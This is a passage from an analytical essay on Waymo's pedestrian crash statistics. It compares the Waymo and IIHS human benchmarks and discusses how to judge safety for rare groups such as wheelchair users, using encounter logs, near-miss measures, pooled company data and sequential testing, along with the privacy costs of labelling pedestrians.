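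The two human benchmarks differ much more than they appear to in the table. Waymo expects human drivers to injure pedestrians in 34 crashes per 100 million miles, whereas the IIHS figure is about eight. Part of the difference is that Waymo raises the human figure by almost half to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police. Much of the rest is probably because Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the areas where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used averages for whole urban areas. Waymo's weighting is the better comparison in principle, since a quiet suburb has fewer pedestrians.

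The choice of benchmark affects the size of the estimated reduction more than the overall conclusion. On the IIHS benchmark, human drivers would have had about 23 pedestrian crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's seven would be 69% fewer, with an interval of 37% to 88%. The definitions don't quite match, but the result is still clearly better than the human average.

Other objections are harder to quantify. Human mileage data come as annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the time of day. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues warn that beating it does not make a fleet "safe".

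The common objection that empty cars make automated vehicles look safer has little force for pedestrians, who are just as exposed whether or not the car has a passenger. Empty cars matter more for total injuries because they have no occupants to hurt. About half of the driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap in injuries between automated and human-driven vehicles.

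The results also come from one company in a few American cities. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee says it remains unconvinced that American safety results will carry over to London's complex road network.

### What seven crashes reveal about groups

Waymo divides its results by city, severity and type of crash, but not by the pedestrian's age, disability or skin tone. The child in Santa Monica is probably one of the seven.

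Waymo's total limits how often its cars can be injuring pedestrians in large groups, even though nobody has published a breakdown by group. With 95% confidence, Waymo's true rate is no more than about 13 pedestrian injury crashes in 271 million miles, or 14% of the human benchmark. If a group suffers more than 14% of the pedestrian injuries that human drivers cause, Waymo's cars must injure that group less often than human drivers do. Men and women probably each exceed that share. On the IIHS benchmark, however, the threshold rises to 57%, and few groups suffer that large a share of the injuries.

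The total does not guarantee this for groups below that size. Suppose a group suffers 5% of the pedestrian injuries that human drivers cause. Human drivers would then have injured its members in about 4.7 crashes over the same distance. If all seven of Waymo's crashes involved this group, its cars would have injured these people about 50% more often than human drivers do, even though the overall reduction would still be 93%.

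If wheelchair users suffer 1% of the injuries, human drivers would have caused 0.93 crashes that injured a wheelchair user, on average. A fleet no safer for wheelchair users than human drivers would still have a 39% chance of injuring none of them. Waymo would need to drive about 870 million miles without injuring a wheelchair user to show that it is safer for them than human drivers are. At its current pace, it could reach that total in about three years. This is much more realistic than the 148 billion miles needed for deaths, but it requires someone to record which pedestrians used wheelchairs, both in Waymo's crashes and in those of human drivers.

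The federal crash reports are a poor source of this information. Companies write the crash descriptions themselves, and Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all of them had parts blacked out. Jang used a language model to classify the descriptions and compared the results with the coded fields in the same reports. In at least 18% of crashes in which an airbag went off, the description didn't mention it, so descriptions may well also leave out details such as a walking stick.

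### The missing denominator

Suppose two crash reports in one year describe injuries to wheelchair users. Two injuries may be a good result if the fleet passed a million wheelchair users that year, but they are alarming if it passed 5,000. The number of miles driven doesn't show how many it passed, because a car can drive a long way without meeting anyone in a wheelchair.

Jang compares the share of each crash type instead of the crash rate, so the method doesn't need mileage data. For example, crashes that happen while turning across another vehicle's path make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. Researchers could use the same method to test whether wheelchair users make up a larger share of the pedestrians hit by automated cars than of those hit by human drivers.

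Comparing a group's share of injuries can mislead when a self-driving fleet reduces injuries more for some groups than for others. If human drivers injure 90 adults and 10 children, and the fleet injures three of each over the same distance, the children's share rises from 10% to 50% even though the number of injured children falls by 70%.

A log of encounters would supply the missing number. Waymo drove 50.7 million miles between the March and June updates, or almost four million a week. If its cars pass one pedestrian per mile, and one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair (both guesses for illustration), they pass wheelchair users almost 4,000 times a week. That is more than the 2,546 encounters in the single-group test described earlier, though some people would be counted more than once.

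The car's own software can't produce this log alone, because it would leave out the people it missed. An offline model like the one described earlier has to review the recordings. It can identify someone in the frames where they were closest to the car, then work backwards to find when the car first detected them. Companies would also have to save random stretches of driving, as well as the moments when the car braked hard.

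Labels for rare groups need checking by hand. Suppose the offline model recognises 90% of wheelchair users and wrongly labels 0.5% of other pedestrians as wheelchair users. Only about 15% of the people it labels as wheelchair users will be using a wheelchair, because other pedestrians are so much more common. Staff can review the people labelled as wheelchair users, and check a random sample of the other pedestrians to estimate how many wheelchair users the model misses.

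Testers could use an encounter log to measure a miss rate on real streets and compare it with a fixed limit, but not with the miss rate of human drivers, who keep no such log.

### Near misses

Near misses are more common than injuries and closer to harm than missed detections. A common measure is time to collision, the distance between the car and the pedestrian divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car moving at 8 metres per second would reach a person standing 12 metres ahead in 1.5 seconds. Testers could count every encounter in which this time falls below a chosen threshold.

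Some dangers to children would never show up in crash totals, because a car can pass many stopped school buses before a child steps out in front of it. In 2025, NHTSA began investigating a Waymo car that had passed a stopped school bus with its stop arm extended. Because the fleet had driven 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week, the agency concluded that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles.

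Near misses can substitute for injuries only if they predict them, and the ratio of injuries to near misses may differ between groups. Suppose there is one injury for every 200 near misses among most pedestrians, but one for every 50 among wheelchair users, who can't jump back onto the kerb. If both groups have the same near-miss rate, wheelchair users are injured four times as often. Checking the ratio for a group requires injury data on that group, which testers lack. Recordings from human-driven cars could help, since human drivers injure far more people.

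Near-miss counts also depend on driving style. A car that stops well short of everyone will have few near misses even if its detector is mediocre, while a car that brakes late for people it detected early will have many. Both counts help show how dangerous the car is, but developers also need detection data to know what to fix.

A car can also cause an injury without touching anyone. To match police data, Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched the car. It would leave out an older person who falls while hurrying out of the car's way. Such falls seem likely to affect people with walking frames more than others, so near-miss reviews should look for them.

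### Pooling data across companies

Several companies together will encounter people from a rare group sooner than one company will. Researchers can't currently combine the companies' data, because only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate crash rates. Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require every company to report its miles by month, location and whether a human was supervising. They also recommend one main record per crash, and injury codes that match those in police databases.

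Crash records need common definitions as much as common forms. Jang found that Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, whereas Cruise, a robotaxi company that stopped driverless operations in 2023, entered a remote operator. A researcher who selected only "none" for 2021 to 2024 would get 455 crashes from Waymo and one from all other companies combined.

Pooling can also hide one company's poor safety record when most of the data comes from a safer company. Suppose a small operator drives 10 million miles and has about 17 crashes that injure pedestrians, five times the rate for human drivers. Combined with Waymo's record, the total is 24 crashes, 75% fewer than the 96 that human drivers would have had. Regulators should pool data to study rare groups, but also publish each company's total separately.

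### When to look, and when to stop

Waymo updates its figures every quarter, and each update is another chance for a lucky result. This would matter for a small group, but it makes no difference to Waymo's overall pedestrian figure, because the gap between seven crashes and 93 is far too large to be luck.

Suppose human drivers would injure an average of one member of a group per quarter over the fleet's mileage, and the fleet is exactly as dangerous. If analysts test after every quarter whether the fleet is safer, using the usual 5% level, they have about a 12% chance of at least one false success within three years. They can prevent this higher error rate by fixing the date of a single test in advance, or by using a sequential test like Wald's.

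Companies should respond to evidence of danger faster than they can show safety, without waiting for a confidence interval before investigating. If wheelchair users suffer 1% of the injuries that human drivers cause, and Waymo's 93% reduction applied equally to them, the probability of two or more crashes injuring them in 271 million miles would be about 0.2%. A company could commit beforehand to restrict its service after the second such crash until it had found the cause.

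Software updates make crash totals even less suitable for detecting new risks. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because each version has too few on its own. But a new version could be worse for one group while barely changing the total. At Waymo's current mileage and crash rate, a version that tripled the risk to all pedestrians would still have a 62% chance of at most one pedestrian injury crash in its first month. The increase would be even harder to detect in a group that makes up 1% of victims. Encounter logs could reveal a higher miss rate within weeks, so monitoring after release should rely on them first and use crashes as a check.

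### The privacy cost

Logging encounters by group means recording strangers' disabilities or skin tone without asking them. People in the rarest groups are the easiest to identify. If only one person on a street uses a powered wheelchair, a log of times and places records that person's movements, even without a name or a face.

Waymo's public crash files give the day and location of each crash, usually with a postcode. Adding "wheelchair user" to a record could let neighbours identify the victim and learn details of their injury.

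A company can reduce the intrusion by labeling only a sample of pedestrians. If 0.1% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, it would have to label around 384,000 people to estimate that share to within about a tenth of its value. Assuming one pedestrian per mile, which is a guess, that is about a tenth of the pedestrians Waymo passes in a week. The company could then keep the counts and delete the labels.

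Finding missed wheelchair users takes more labelling than this, but the details can stay with the company or an independent auditor. They could publish totals by city and quarter, merging any count small enough to identify someone. Investigators can ask people injured in crashes, or their families, directly, which is more respectful and more accurate than guessing from a picture.
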